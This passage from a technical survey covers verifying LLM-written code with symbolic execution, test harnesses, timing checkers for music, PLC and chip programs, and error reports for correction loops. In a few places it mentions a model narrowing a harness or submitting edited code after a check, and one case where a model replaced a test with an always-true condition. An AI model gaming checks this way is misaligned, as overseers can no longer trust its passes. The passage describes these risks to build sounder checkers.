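A script counts as successful in these figures if it finishes within 120 seconds without an error message, even if it changes the wrong net. In a separate test, one in five scripts that passed the checks still failed in OpenROAD. Jayasuriya and colleagues reduced this share to 6.7% by filtering out scripts with unfamiliar function names, an erratic repair history, or many calls that the checks couldn't cover.

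The graph is also a weak point because the model generates it. The model's graph exactly matched the correct one for every prompt of fewer than eight words, but for only 31% of the longest prompts. If the single call to the real tool fails, it is better to return the error to the model than to stop. There is little reason to delay running ordinary functions that finish in milliseconds.

### SymDec from start to finish

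SymDec is a good design to copy because it includes all five stages. It starts with C code from Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs source code from compiled programs. That code often fails to compile or behaves differently from the original binary, so a language model edits it until it compiles and behaves the same. The user supplies the function's address in the binary, its argument and return types, and ten tests.

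Before running anything, SymDec chooses a layout for the function's inputs and outputs. The layout specifies how to represent each number, how many bytes to allocate for each pointer, and which bytes to read back when the function returns. For a function that reads a number from text, the layout might include 32 unknown bytes for the text and one integer for the result. SymDec takes the buffer sizes from the argument types, the tests and a configured maximum.

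Real and symbolic runs share this layout, so SymDec can turn any of the solver's solutions into a real call and give both programs the same bytes. Including the output buffers matters because a function can return the right status code and still write the wrong number to memory.

angr then explores the original and the candidate separately. Decompiling and recompiling a function can rearrange its branches, so a checker that tried to match the two step by step would reject many correct candidates. SymDec needs only a list of paths for each program, with the path condition and the outputs of each path.

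There are usually too many paths to explore them all, so the order matters. SymDec's scheduler alternates between two ways of choosing the next path. One favors paths that have reached code no run has visited. Code executed by the tests counts as visited, so this method directs the search toward code the tests missed. The other favors paths with an unusual history, even in familiar code. For example, a single test executes every line of the faulty buffer check, so a search guided only by coverage would not prioritize it again. The scheduler also occasionally advances the path that has waited longest.

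In 60 seconds, this search produced inputs that covered 92.9% of the branches in the functions Hu and colleagues tested, compared with 74.7% for the ten supplied tests. In a separate test on one of their two sets of functions, extending the search to an hour added little coverage. A fuzzer with access to the source code covered about as much, at 93.3%. The argument for symbolic execution therefore depends less on coverage than on the next step, where the solver searches directly for a difference.

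That step repeats the query from the buffer example for each pair of paths, with the output buffers included. Two programs with 800 paths each would have 640,000 pairs, so SymDec limits the time for each query and for the whole comparison.

About a fifth of the functions use floating-point numbers. SymDec uses Bitwuzla, a solver with built-in floating-point operations, for these functions. Some programs also manipulate the individual bits of a floating-point number. If SymDec can't translate such code for Bitwuzla, it falls back on Z3, which may run out of time.

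SymDec replays each input that the solver finds. It runs ARM64 programs in an emulator, so the checker doesn't need an ARM machine. SymDec doesn't accept a candidate with a confirmed difference, or with a suspected difference that replay has neither confirmed nor ruled out.

SymDec accepts only the exact version of the code it has examined, so a model can't pass the symbolic comparison, then tidy up the code and submit the new version unchecked. Storing a hash of the source code with each result is enough to enforce this rule.

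Hu and colleagues used these limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Symbolic exploration | 60 seconds per binary |
| Paths | 800 |
| Execution steps | 12,000 |
| Memory for the analysis | 24 GiB |
| Patches the model may try | 3 |
| Extra analyses the model may request | 6 |

SymDec records whether a comparison finished or hit one of these limits, because a pass is weaker evidence if the comparison didn't finish. Even a finished comparison covers only what the layout and the engine's models describe, so it will miss a bug that appears only with larger buffers. Functions that depend on files, global variables, several threads or the kernel need additional models.

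The checker can also have the opposite problem and report a real difference on an input that the application never supplies. The builder can exclude such inputs by adding constraints to the layout. These constraints act as a precondition and can be too strict in the ways the previous section described.

### Writing and repairing a test harness

SymDec generates the code that calls the function, because it knows the argument types and allocates the memory itself. A function inside a larger project may need a partly filled data structure, an open connection or the results of other functions. A symbolic engine can't start until a harness, a small program written for the purpose, supplies these things. For the buffer check, a harness for KLEE is short:

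```c
int main(void) {
  uint32_t offset, length, capacity;
  klee_make_symbolic(&offset, sizeof offset, "offset");
  klee_make_symbolic(&length, sizeof length, "length");
  klee_make_symbolic(&capacity, sizeof capacity, "capacity");

  klee_assert(candidate(offset, length, capacity)
              == reference(offset, length, capacity));
  return 0;
}
```

The first three calls replace the numbers with unknowns, and the assertion fails on any input where the two versions differ.

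A harness for a function that takes pointers has to allocate real memory for them and make the contents unknown. If the pointers themselves were unknown, KLEE would report errors for addresses that no caller would pass. The harness may also contain stubs, which are short replacements for functions outside the part under test. If a stub's result affects which branch the program takes, the stub should return an unknown value, because a fixed one would keep KLEE from exploring the other branch.

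Mistakes in a harness can cause false error reports or hide real bugs. Suppose the buffer check is in a function that copies data out of a structure that stores both the buffer and its capacity. In the real program, the stored capacity always equals the buffer's size. If the harness allocates 64 bytes but leaves the capacity unknown, KLEE will report overflows that can't happen. If the harness assumes that offset and length are each at most 64, their sum can never wrap, so KLEE will miss the real bug.

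A language model can write the harness and repair it using feedback from the compiler and the engine. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* describes a system that does this for large C and C++ projects. Developers can use the same method on their own code. The model first reads the relevant type definitions, then writes the harness and tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the system identifies the kind of error, such as a missing structure field or a conflicting declaration. It then looks up the correct definition in the project and adds it to the compiler's message.

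This feedback seems essential, because 228 of 281 harnesses failed to compile in a comparison where the model had only one attempt and saw only the project's public function declarations.

Once the harness compiles, a KLEE run has one of three outcomes. The last column adapts the response to checking one's own code.

| Outcome | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Target not reached | the run never got to the code under test | tell the model which functions the run entered, so that it can repair the harness |
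| Target reached | the harness works, and KLEE has found no error so far | leave the harness alone and let KLEE continue |
| Error triggered | KLEE has an input that causes an error | replay the input on the real program |

To detect the second outcome, the system places an assertion that always fails just after the target. The builder should remove this assertion before the actual check, because it ends every path that reaches it. In one repair, the model had replaced a test for missing data with a condition that was always true, and the run never reached the target. The model fixed this by restoring the test and having the harness supply the data. Changing the inputs is usually safer than changing the code under test, because if the code changes, KLEE checks a different program.

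The original system looks for vulnerabilities, so when a run reaches the target without an error, the model may tighten the inputs to provoke one, for up to 15 more attempts. A developer checking a candidate shouldn't copy this step, because it makes the model more likely to invent situations that can't occur. If the run never reaches the target, the checker must report the result as unknown, because KLEE hasn't checked the target code.

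Replay matters even more with a harness, because the stubs and made-up data may be unrealistic. KLEE triggered 1,345 errors in the generated harnesses, but only 421 recurred when the system replayed them on the unmodified projects. Some of the others may have been real errors that the replay couldn't reproduce. For example, SQLite's internal functions need a working database, which the solver's raw bytes couldn't recreate.

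The method also failed on two other libraries that need elaborate setup. No harness for OpenSSL compiled, and the model couldn't complete the setup for curl, a library for transferring data, within 60 turns. Developers checking their own code can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the setup once by hand and letting the model write the rest.

A harness needs its own checks before it is used to test a candidate. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) lists three that are common in fuzzing. The harness must call the target function, it must run for 30 to 60 seconds without crashing because of a bug in the harness itself, and fuzzing with it must reach new code.

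None of these would reveal a harness that assumes too much about its inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that checks for narrowed inputs and for changes that remove the code in question. It returns any failure to the model for repair. If the model reports that it can't find a valid repair, the system leaves the question unresolved.

Existing tests are a good source of realistic calls. *HarnessLLM* (2026) traces how developers' tests call each function in a Rust project, then builds harnesses that make similar calls with unknown arguments and run in Kani, a verifier for Rust. Following the tests avoids many misuses of the project's functions, but a function gets no harness until a test calls it. Unrestricted arguments may also include values that real callers never pass.

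Once the harness works, the checker should keep its own copy of it, as it does with the contract. Otherwise the model could narrow the harness after a failed check instead of fixing the candidate.

### Using a language model as the executor

Conventional engines can't handle all software. KLEE, for example, has poor support for floating-point numbers. A language model can process almost any programming language and can often describe what library functions do, so several systems use a model for part of the engine's work. But the model may wrongly predict how the program runs.

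Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Concolic Execution*, reduce this risk by running the program on every input the model proposes. Their tool, ConcoLLMic, first has a model add logging statements to the source code, so that each run records which parts it entered. It then runs the program on an ordinary input and looks for another input that would take a different branch. One agent (a model that can use tools) chooses an unexplored branch and describes, in words, code or a formula, what an input must satisfy to reach it. A second agent uses Z3 and Python to search for such an input. ConcoLLMic then runs the program on that input and checks the log to see whether it reached the intended lines.

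One example program takes two numbers and fails if there are 20 or fewer 32-bit floating-point numbers between them. A conventional engine would follow the counting loop one step at a time and build a formula with hundreds of conditions. Instead, the first agent stated the requirement in a sentence, and the second wrote a short Python script that counted up from 1.0 and found that 1.000002384185791 meets the requirement as the other number.

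ConcoLLMic covered on average 115% to 233% more branches than four conventional engines, including KLEE, on eight C and C++ programs. It also worked on a network library that none of those engines supported, and on programs that combine two languages, such as Python and C.

An agent's mistake usually wastes some time but doesn't make ConcoLLMic report a false error, because every reported error comes from a real run. The log is less reliable because a model inserted the logging statements. When the log indicated that an input had reached its intended lines, it was right 84% of the time. The agents may also miss an input that would reach a branch. ConcoLLMic could therefore supply a correction loop with counterexamples, but it can't show that a candidate and its reference always agree, which a solver can sometimes do.

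The tool by Li and colleagues replaces the solver with a language model and relies on the model's answer without running the code. The tool groups all the paths that execute the same statements and removes statements that don't affect the property in question. It then asks the model whether the property holds for the remaining code. A loop that KLEE might unroll forever becomes part of a single question, so the analysis always ends.

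On 31 programs with handwritten conditions, seven models averaged 72.4% correct answers with this method, compared with 65.9% when they read each program whole. Li and colleagues list complex integer and Boolean reasoning among the method's weaknesses, and a model needs this kind of reasoning to notice that a 32-bit sum can wrap around to 0, as in the buffer check.

Checking robot code without running it is attractive because a faulty program can crash a drone and a simulator takes expertise to set up. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to read the control code and describe in words the flight it would produce. This model receives definitions of the drone's commands, rules such as "the vertical coordinate decreases as the drone climbs", and worked examples. A second model compares the description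 with the task and reports any mismatch to the model that writes the code.

On 20 tasks, the final programs succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, about as often as when a real simulator supplied the descriptions. When a model judged the code without first describing the flight, the programs succeeded only 25% to 55% of the time.

The descriptions were accurate for 97.5% of the programs with one model and 100% with another. But these programs were all correct, so a model that described what the code was supposed to do would have scored just as well. On faulty programs, which are a better test of the risk, the second model judged 90% to 92% correctly, compared with 92% to 93% using descriptions from a real simulator. The tasks were short, with 6 to 19 actions each, and longer programs would give the model more chances to make mistakes.

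Lee and Huang's experiments show that a model can misjudge code when it traces the code instead of running it. In one example, a model traced a faulty program for rotating a list and concluded that the output was correct. Running the program produced [3, 1, 2] instead of [2, 3, 1]. When Lee and Huang replaced real runs with the model's own reasoning about what the code would do, the share of CodeContests problems that GPT-4o solved fell from 77.0% to 69.1%, a drop of about 13 problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably trace code more accurately, but running a short program takes seconds and shows the actual output.

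Imagined runs can still be useful as an early filter. Lee and Huang's full system has the model trace each new program on a sample input before running it, and without this step the share fell even further, to 64.0%. In robotics, a text-based simulation could also catch obvious mistakes before the program goes through a final acceptance test in a slower simulator.

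## Checking timing

Code can compile, run and compute the right values, but at the wrong moment. The checkers in the previous section would often miss this, because they compare what a function returns and not when it returns it. The term "timing violation" has three meanings, and each needs a different kind of check:

| Meaning | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| An event is off its required place in logical time | a drum beat comes an eighth of a cycle late | the exact time of every event |
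| An output is wrong in a given control cycle | a light comes on one cycle after the sensor detects motion | the outputs after every cycle, on a simulated clock |
| The hardware misses a physical deadline | a task takes 12 milliseconds when it has 10, or a signal crosses a chip too slowly | a model of the hardware, or measurements on it |

Logical time is time as the program counts it, in beats, steps or cycles. A symbolic or exact evaluator can find the first two kinds of violation, because they follow from the program and its inputs. The third kind also depends on the processor or the wiring. A path condition determines which instructions run, but the same instruction can take many times longer when its data isn't in the processor's cache.

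### Exact time in music programs

StruSpec, Ding's checker for Strudel music programs, works in logical time. Suppose a user asks for a two-track loop at 120 beats per minute, with a kick drum on every quarter-cycle and four bass notes per cycle between MIDI notes 36 and 48 (MIDI is a standard that numbers the pitches). A model writes this program, simplified from Ding's example:

```js
stack(
  s("bd*4").late(1/8),
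  note("c2 eb2 g2 bb2")
)
```

The first track spreads four kicks evenly over each cycle, then `late(1/8)` delays them all by an eighth of a cycle. The program runs without an error. (Ding's version has the bass notes in angle brackets. In Strudel, that plays only one of them per cycle, so it would also break the requirement for four, which Ding lists as satisfied.)

StruSpec checks the program against a contract that can contain four kinds of requirement:

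| Requirement | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | the program's clock runs at the requested rate | 120 beats per minute |
| Onset grid | (begin − offset) mod step = 0 for every event | kick: offset 0, step 1/4 |
| Pitch range | every note lies between two limits | bass: 36 to 48 |
| Event count | the number of events that begin in each window is exactly, at least or at most *k* | bass: exactly 4 per cycle |

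Each requirement applies over a fixed number of cycles, here four. The contract doesn't cover whether the music is any good.

The evaluator runs the program in Strudel's official runtime and records when each event begins. Without the delay, the kicks in the first cycle would begin at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With it, they begin at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. For the first kick, the grid rule gives

(1/8 − 0) mod 1/4 = 1/8

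The result should be 0. The other kicks also leave a remainder of 1/8, so every kick is off the grid. If a cycle has four beats, each comes a quarter of a second late. StruSpec returns a counterexample with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | violated |
| Requirement | kicks begin at multiples of 1/4 |
| Event | the first kick, which begins at 1/8 |
| Expected | the nearest allowed times, 0 and 1/4 |
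| Source | the part of the program that contains `late(1/8)` |
| Cause | `bd*4` created the event and `late` moved it |
| Keep | the requirements that the program already meets |

StruSpec can point to `late(1/8)` because it records which parts of the program created and changed each event. In 108 test cases, it found the right place in the code every time with these records and never without them. Counterexamples like this one led to more successful repairs than a general failure message did, as the next section describes.

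Exact fractions also prevent false alarms. With JavaScript's ordinary floating-point numbers, 0.3 mod 0.1 gives 0.09999999999999998 instead of 0, so a correct event would look wrong. A checker could allow a small tolerance, but it would then accept events that are slightly late.

An event can begin before the recording starts. In the example, the last kick of the previous cycle begins at −1/8 and is still sounding at 0. If the evaluator treated the audible part as a new event, it would count an extra kick that seemed to begin exactly on the grid, so StruSpec uses the time when the whole event began. Each window includes its start but not its end, so an event on the boundary belongs to only one window.

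The evaluator returns "violated" if even one event breaks a rule. It returns "satisfied" only if it finds no such event and has a complete record of the relevant cycles. If a track is missing or the clock can't be read, it returns "unknown". StruSpec rejects programs outside a subset of 34 Strudel constructs, because Strudel programs are JavaScript and could otherwise read outside input or behave randomly.

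A pass covers only the recorded cycles, so a program that delays the kick in every eighth cycle could pass a four-cycle check. The horizon should therefore be at least as long as the program's longest repeating pattern.

### Testing the evaluator

An exact evaluator can still apply the wrong rules, so Ding tested it in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewers applied the written rules to 50 cases | agreement on 45, then on all 50 after Ding clarified the rules |
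| The official runtime and a second implementation, written without Strudel's code, ran 100,000 generated programs | identical events for 99,999 programs; one exceeded its budget |
| Ding made 1,200 changes with predictable effects, such as shifting a pattern in time | all behaved as predicted |
| The checker judged 500 generated cases with known verdicts | all correct |
| A reviewer judged 240 requirements on 96 programs written by models | the checker agreed on all of them |

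The five disagreements in the first test were about ambiguities in the rules, such as whether an event cut off by the edge of a window counts as new. A builder who writes a second implementation from ambiguous rules might misread them the same way both times, and comparing the two implementations wouldn't reveal the mistake, so it is worth having other people apply the rules by hand first.

### Programs that run but break the contract

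Ding gave 200 requests to four models, five times each, and checked the resulting 4,000 programs:

| Stage reached | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the required format | 3,674 | 91.85% |
| Compiled | 3,241 | 81.03% |
| Gave a complete trace of both tracks | 2,561 | 64.03% |
| Met every requirement | 639 | 15.98% |

A benchmark that only compiled the programs would have counted five times as many successes.

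The last figure depends heavily on the requests. Half of the requests came from people with musical expertise, and 969 of the 970 complete traces for them broke at least one requirement. Ding attributes this to those requests having more requirements and to an interface that expected particular track names. For the other half, which Ding constructed for the benchmark, about 32% of the programs met every requirement.

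For these tests, Ding had contracts prepared in advance. A real user doesn't supply one, so the system has to extract it from the request. In a separate test of 600 automatic extractions, 574 produced a contract that the checker could run, but only 46 of the 600 (7.67%) matched the intended one. In the other cases, the system either had no usable contract or would have checked the program against the wrong requirements. In a later experiment, Ding had the people who wrote the requests confirm the extracted requirements first, much as Astrogator's users confirm its queries. A builder should do the same, since exact arithmetic doesn't help if the contract specifies the wrong grid.

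### Comparing outputs after every control cycle

Factories run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that repeat a cycle called a scan. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. An output that is wrong for even one scan can switch on a machine at the wrong moment.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CycleBench, a set of 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common language for these controllers. Each task has a reference program and one or more input scenarios, and the full set covers 61,424 scans. The evaluator runs the candidate and the reference with the same inputs and simulated clock, then compares every output after every scan. It doesn't shift one trace to line it up with the other, so an output that changes one scan late counts as an error.

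One of the tasks is a shift register, which moves four stored bits along by one place and puts a new bit, `D0`, in the first. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the wrong order:

```
(* reference *)        (* candidate *)
Q3 := Q2;              Q0 := D0;
Q2 := Q1;              Q1 := Q0;
Q1 := Q0;              Q2 := Q1;
Q0 := D0;              Q3 := Q2;
```

The candidate overwrites `Q0` before copying it, so the new bit reaches all four places in one scan instead of four. The scenario reveals this only briefly:

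| Scan | Action | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | reset | 0000 | 0000 |

A checker that looked only at the final outputs would pass this program.

Chen and colleagues generated programs with eight models and four existing methods. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% matched the reference in every scan, a gap of 11.92 percentage points. To find out how much the frequency of checking matters, they took 157 programs that had failed this comparison and checked the same recorded outputs less often:

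| Scans checked | Failures missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 0% |
| Every second scan | 11 | 7.01% |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 21.66% |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 29.94% |
| Only the last scan | 98 | 62.42% |

Sampling misses errors that disappear between two checks. The shift register is wrong only in scans 12 and 13, so checks at scans 10 and 15 miss the error. Checking every fifth scan has a one-in-five chance of catching an error that lasts one scan and always catches one that lasts five. Of the 157 failing programs, 144 matched the reference again later in the same scenario, and 115 were never wrong for more than five scans in a row. Checking every fifth scan missed between 12% and 28% of the failures, depending on which scan the sampling started from.

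A reviewer attributed only 25 of the 157 failures mainly to timing or the order of calls. In one, the program called a timer before giving it the current reading from a motion sensor, so the light came on one scan late. Other programs had faulty arithmetic or handled a reset incorrectly. Comparing every scan catches any of these errors that a scenario triggers.

Symbolic execution can search for such a scenario by treating the inputs at each scan as unknowns. For the shift register, the solver would need only one shift, because shifting a 1 into an empty register gives 1000 in the reference and 1111 in the candidate. The earlier tools that Chen and colleagues list include SymPLC, which explores PLC programs symbolically, and STbmc, which checks timing properties over a limited number of steps. The limit matters because each extra scan multiplies the number of paths. A ten-second delay lasts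 1,000 scans of ten milliseconds, which is usually too many to explore. Simulating a longer scan interval reduces the number of scans but may hide errors that last only a few milliseconds.

### Choosing between candidates: CycleGen

Chen and colleagues also built CycleGen, which generates five candidates for each task and gives the model one chance to repair any that don't compile. The same model has already written tests with expected outputs for each scan, and CycleGen selects the candidate that does best on them. CycleGen matched the reference on 83.31% of tasks, compared with 74.63% for a single attempt, but used more than nine times as many tokens.

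Most of the improvement came from having more candidates. Taking the first usable candidate of five, without repairs or tests, gave 79.94%. With the repairs in place, selecting by test results added only 1.62 points.

The tests were often wrong. In a trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 of the model-written test suites on the reference programs. The suites predicted 84% of the scans correctly, but only 75 of the 138 accepted the correct program on every case. Selecting among candidates can tolerate some of these errors because every candidate runs on the same tests, but the errors would do more harm in a correction loop.

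CycleBench's clock advances by the same amount after each scan, however long the program takes to compute. A program that needs 50 milliseconds for a 10-millisecond scan could pass. *PLCWorld* (2026) adds deadlines by running generated controllers in simulated industrial plants, with 100 tasks under 473 conditions. The task deadlines are mostly generous, with a median of 3.69 times the time the reference controller needed. They also use simulated time, so they can identify controllers that are slow to complete a task but don't establish that a real processor can finish each scan in time.

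### Signal delays in chips

Chip designers already have standard tools for checking whether signals arrive on time. A chip stores values in registers, which update on the ticks of a clock. Between two ticks, a signal has to travel from one register through a series of logic gates to the next register. The time left over is called the slack. If the clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds and a signal needs 2.3, the slack is −0.3 nanoseconds, and the second register may store the wrong value.

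A static timing analyser adds up the delays along every path between registers. It needs each gate's delay and, for an accurate result, the chip's final layout, because long wires slow signals down. Like symbolic execution, it covers all inputs at once. But it doesn't normally solve path conditions, so it may report a violation on a path that no input can activate. Engineers list these paths as exceptions in a timing script, along with the clock speeds and permitted delays.

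This script acts as the contract, and it can run without an error while constraining the wrong thing. In *SDCoder*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which signals from a certain register may take two clock cycles instead of one. An early version of their model wrote the correct number of cycles but started the exception at an input port instead of the register. The timing analyser, OpenSTA, loaded the script without an error. It would then hold the register's signals to too strict a limit and give the input port's signals an extra cycle they shouldn't have. The second mistake is worse because it can hide a real violation.

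To catch such errors, Zou and colleagues run the script in OpenSTA, export the resulting constraints and compare them with those from a reference script. Scripts that are written differently still match if they have the same effect. The comparison rejected all 386 scripts in which the researchers had planted errors. Of the scripts GPT-6.1-sol wrote for 140 tasks, 129 loaded cleanly, but only 94 set the right constraints. On the 40 tasks with unusual constraints, 18 of its scripts ran but were wrong, even after the researchers had corrected some invalid commands. Some scripts excluded paths that OpenSTA should have checked, and others set a second delay that overwrote the first.

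SDCoder, a smaller model that Zou and colleagues trained to write these scripts, set the right constraints on 126 of the 140 tasks. They first used OpenSTA's results as a reward, but the model never learned to write the exceptions that allow extra cycles. It produced no correct ones in 512 samples, so there was nothing to reward. After further training on complete correct scripts, it passed 39 of the 40 unusual tasks, up from 4. A correction loop could have the same difficulty. If a model keeps failing to write a certain kind of constraint, a correct example may help more than another error report.

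A new design usually has no reference script, but an engineer can still review the exported constraints, which show what the script does. The checker should then keep its own copy of the script, as with any other contract.

### Returning chip-timing reports to the model

Tests of a chip's function don't reveal slow signals. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 98.1% on VerilogEval, a benchmark for chip code, using a system that includes a loop of simulation and repair. But VerilogEval tests only whether circuits produce the right outputs. Models do much worse when their circuits must also meet a clock speed.

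*ViTAD* (Lv, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the timing report and asks it to rewrite the code. The system first uses the report and the code to trace the slow path back through the signals involved. The model explains the cause from this path, and the system then looks up suitable repairs for that kind of violation. On 54 faults injected into open-source designs, the system fixed 70% to 74%, depending on the model, compared with 54% to 58% for the same models without it. With GPT-4o, the system fixed 65.78% using only the explanation of the cause and 59.64% using only the repair advice. *ViTAD* doesn't report separately whether the repaired circuits still computed the same results.

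*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes that check. Each of its 30 tasks starts with a working circuit that is too slow. An agent reads the timing reports, rewrites the code and can run a quick timing estimate a limited number of times. The evaluator then confirms that the circuit computes the same results, lays out the whole chip and measures the slack. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, met the required speed on 53.3% of the tasks, and on 23% of the tasks no agent did.

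Repairing a slow path can also introduce the second kind of timing violation. A common repair is to split a long calculation with an extra register, but the result may then arrive one clock cycle later. In 25 of the tasks, the evaluator rejects any added delay. The other five allow a stated number of extra cycles, and the evaluator shifts the outputs by that number before comparing them. A builder who permits a delay should likewise state the number of extra cycles in the contract.

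One successful repair avoided an extra cycle. The original circuit added four 16-bit numbers in a single step, and one rewrite that kept this step missed the deadline by 1.73 nanoseconds. GPT-5.4 moved the existing registers into the middle of the calculation, so the circuit stored the sums of two pairs and then added them. Many failed attempts made only small changes, such as trying similar kinds of adder.

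The quick estimate ignored the layout, so many designs passed it and then failed after layout. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that require the agent to trace the slow path to specific lines before editing and to leave a safety margin when it relies on the estimate. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more task. Two weaker models gained three and four tasks. *TimingLLM* (2026) replaces the quick estimate with a language model that predicts the slack from the code, but still relies on full timing analysis for final approval.

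A model can also change the layout instead of the code. *LATCH* (Gu, Youngman and colleagues, 2026) does this for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. When the model chose from nine procedures written by engineers, 98.2% of its attempts passed the validity checks. This fell to 71.4% when it could also issue individual tool commands, and to 17.9% when it constructed its own procedures. In a second experiment, the model used only the engineers' procedures and saw the measured result of each attempt. With up to 12 attempts per design, it raised the maximum clock speed by 10.5% on average when it worked on one version at a time. The average gain rose to 20.3% when it explored several versions and had notes on how well each procedure usually works.

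### Execution time in software

There is little evidence on returning execution times to a model that writes software. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) describes one such feedback loop. GPT-4 wrote code for small devices, and the code ran under the FreeRTOS operating system in the QEMU emulator. The system logged missed deadlines and returned them to GPT-4 along with other errors. Several specialized agents helped reduce the "worst-case execution time" from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds.

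That figure is only the longest time observed in their runs, and another input could take longer. Abtahi and Azim also acknowledge that an emulator can't fully capture the timing of a real device. They measured time with FreeRTOS's tick counter, which typically advances once per millisecond, and that is coarse for differences of this size. The result suggests the feedback helped, but it doesn't show that the code will meet a deadline on real hardware.

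A true worst-case bound has to cover every input and path. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a bounded model checker, notes that tools such as AbsInt's aiT calculate these bounds by combining analysis of the code with a model of the processor. According to the survey, no current tool both calculates these bounds and checks the code's results. *LLTA* (2026) presents an open-source analyser for worst-case execution time. Such analysers generally need an upper limit on the iterations of each loop, so a builder may have to ask the language model to write loops with fixed limits.

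For now, the practical arrangement is to run the analyser as a separate stage after the functional checks, on the program compiled for the device's processor. If the analyser's time bound exceeds the deadline, the loop can report the slowest path to the model. The code may still be fast enough, because the analyser may overestimate the time. If several tasks share a processor, the builder also has to check their scheduling, since a task that meets its own limit can still finish late when others interrupt it.

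## Writing the error report the model receives

When a checker rejects a candidate program, it usually has more information than just that the program failed. It may have recorded the input that triggers the error, the wrong result and the requirements the program still meets. The builder has to decide how much of this to show the model.

### What to put in the report

The faulty buffer-range check, `return offset + length <= capacity;`, accepts a request for four gigabytes from a 64-byte buffer. A full report of this error might look like this:

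```
Verdict:      violated (confirmed by running both programs)
Rule broken:  same result as the reference for all 32-bit
              unsigned values of offset, length and capacity
Input:        offset = 1, length = 4294967295, capacity = 64
Expected:     reject
Observed:     accept
Location:     line 1, offset + length <= capacity
Cause:        offset + length wraps around to 0, and 0 <= 64
Also fails:   offset = 100, length = 4294967196, capacity = 64
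Keep:         passes all tests; accepts every request that the
              reference accepts (shown for all inputs)
```

Most of this comes from stages the checker has already run. To find the cause, the checker can print the value of each part of the expression during replay. The "Keep" line comes partly from the solver query that had no solution. Without that line, the model might fix the overflow by rejecting too many inputs, such as every length above 1,000.

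The second failing input makes the model less likely to write a patch that handles only the first, such as a special case for offset 1. A symbolic engine can also describe the failing inputs in general, because it has their path conditions. In this example, the report could include the rule that the candidate fails whenever offset + length is at least 2³² and the wrapped sum is no greater than the capacity.

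Some failing inputs, such as a list of a million numbers, are too long to write out in a report. The reports in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) avoid this problem by including a short Python program that prints a failing input. They also contain a verdict and an analysis of the bug.

The layout of the report seems to matter less than its content. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested reports in TextWorld, a text-based game where a model must choose valid commands. Reports that gave where the error occurred, which command the model had used and which commands it could have used worked much better than a raw error message. These reports worked about equally well whether they were written as prose or as a list of labelled fields.

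Another advantage of labelled fields is that ordinary code can read them. Ding wrote fixed rules that repair simple errors in Strudel music programs, such as removing an unwanted delay or correcting the tempo. On 1,200 faulty programs, trying these rules first and calling a model only when they failed repaired 91.2%, compared with 85.4% for the model alone, and reduced model calls from 1,493 to 318. The rules repaired all 936 programs with planted faults. On the 126 programs that came from experts' requests, the model alone did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance.

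### How much specific reports help

Ding compared two kinds of error report on 600 Strudel programs that had failed StruSpec's checks. The generic report gave only a high-level failure message, while the localized report gave a full counterexample, like the one for the late kick drum in the previous section. The model had three attempts at each program with each kind of report.

| Model | Repaired with generic reports | Repaired with localized reports |
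|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31 (5.17%) | 96 (16.00%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 (4.33%) | 115 (19.17%) |

The localized reports led to three to four times as many repairs, but more than 80% of the programs remained broken. No report could have helped with 142 of the 600 programs, because their contracts referred to tracks that the program's interface didn't offer, and the checker stopped before comparing events. Excluding these programs, GLM-5.2's repair rate would be 6.8% without localized reports and 21.0% with them. When a contract and an interface don't match, the checker should alert the builder instead of prompting the model to rewrite the program.

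In a follow-up with 192 new requests, the people who wrote the requests confirmed the contracts first. Only 67 of the initial programs ran but broke a musical requirement. With up to eight attempts each, GLM-5.2 repaired 17 of these with localized reports and none with generic ones, while DeepSeek repaired 12 with localized reports and 1 with generic ones. Localized reports also led to fewer attempts that broke a requirement the program had already met (for GLM-5.2, 43 compared with 69). Some of that difference may arise because a successful repair ends the loop, leaving fewer attempts that could break anything.

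These experiments changed several fields at once, whereas Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, added them in steps. They translated 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine into formulas, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. Z3 checked each answer against the requirements, and the model had up to five chances to correct a wrong one.

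| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct on first attempt | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

A generic rejection was hardly better than no feedback. Naming the requirement made a large difference. When the report also included a counterexample, the model corrected 34 of its 35 wrong answers.

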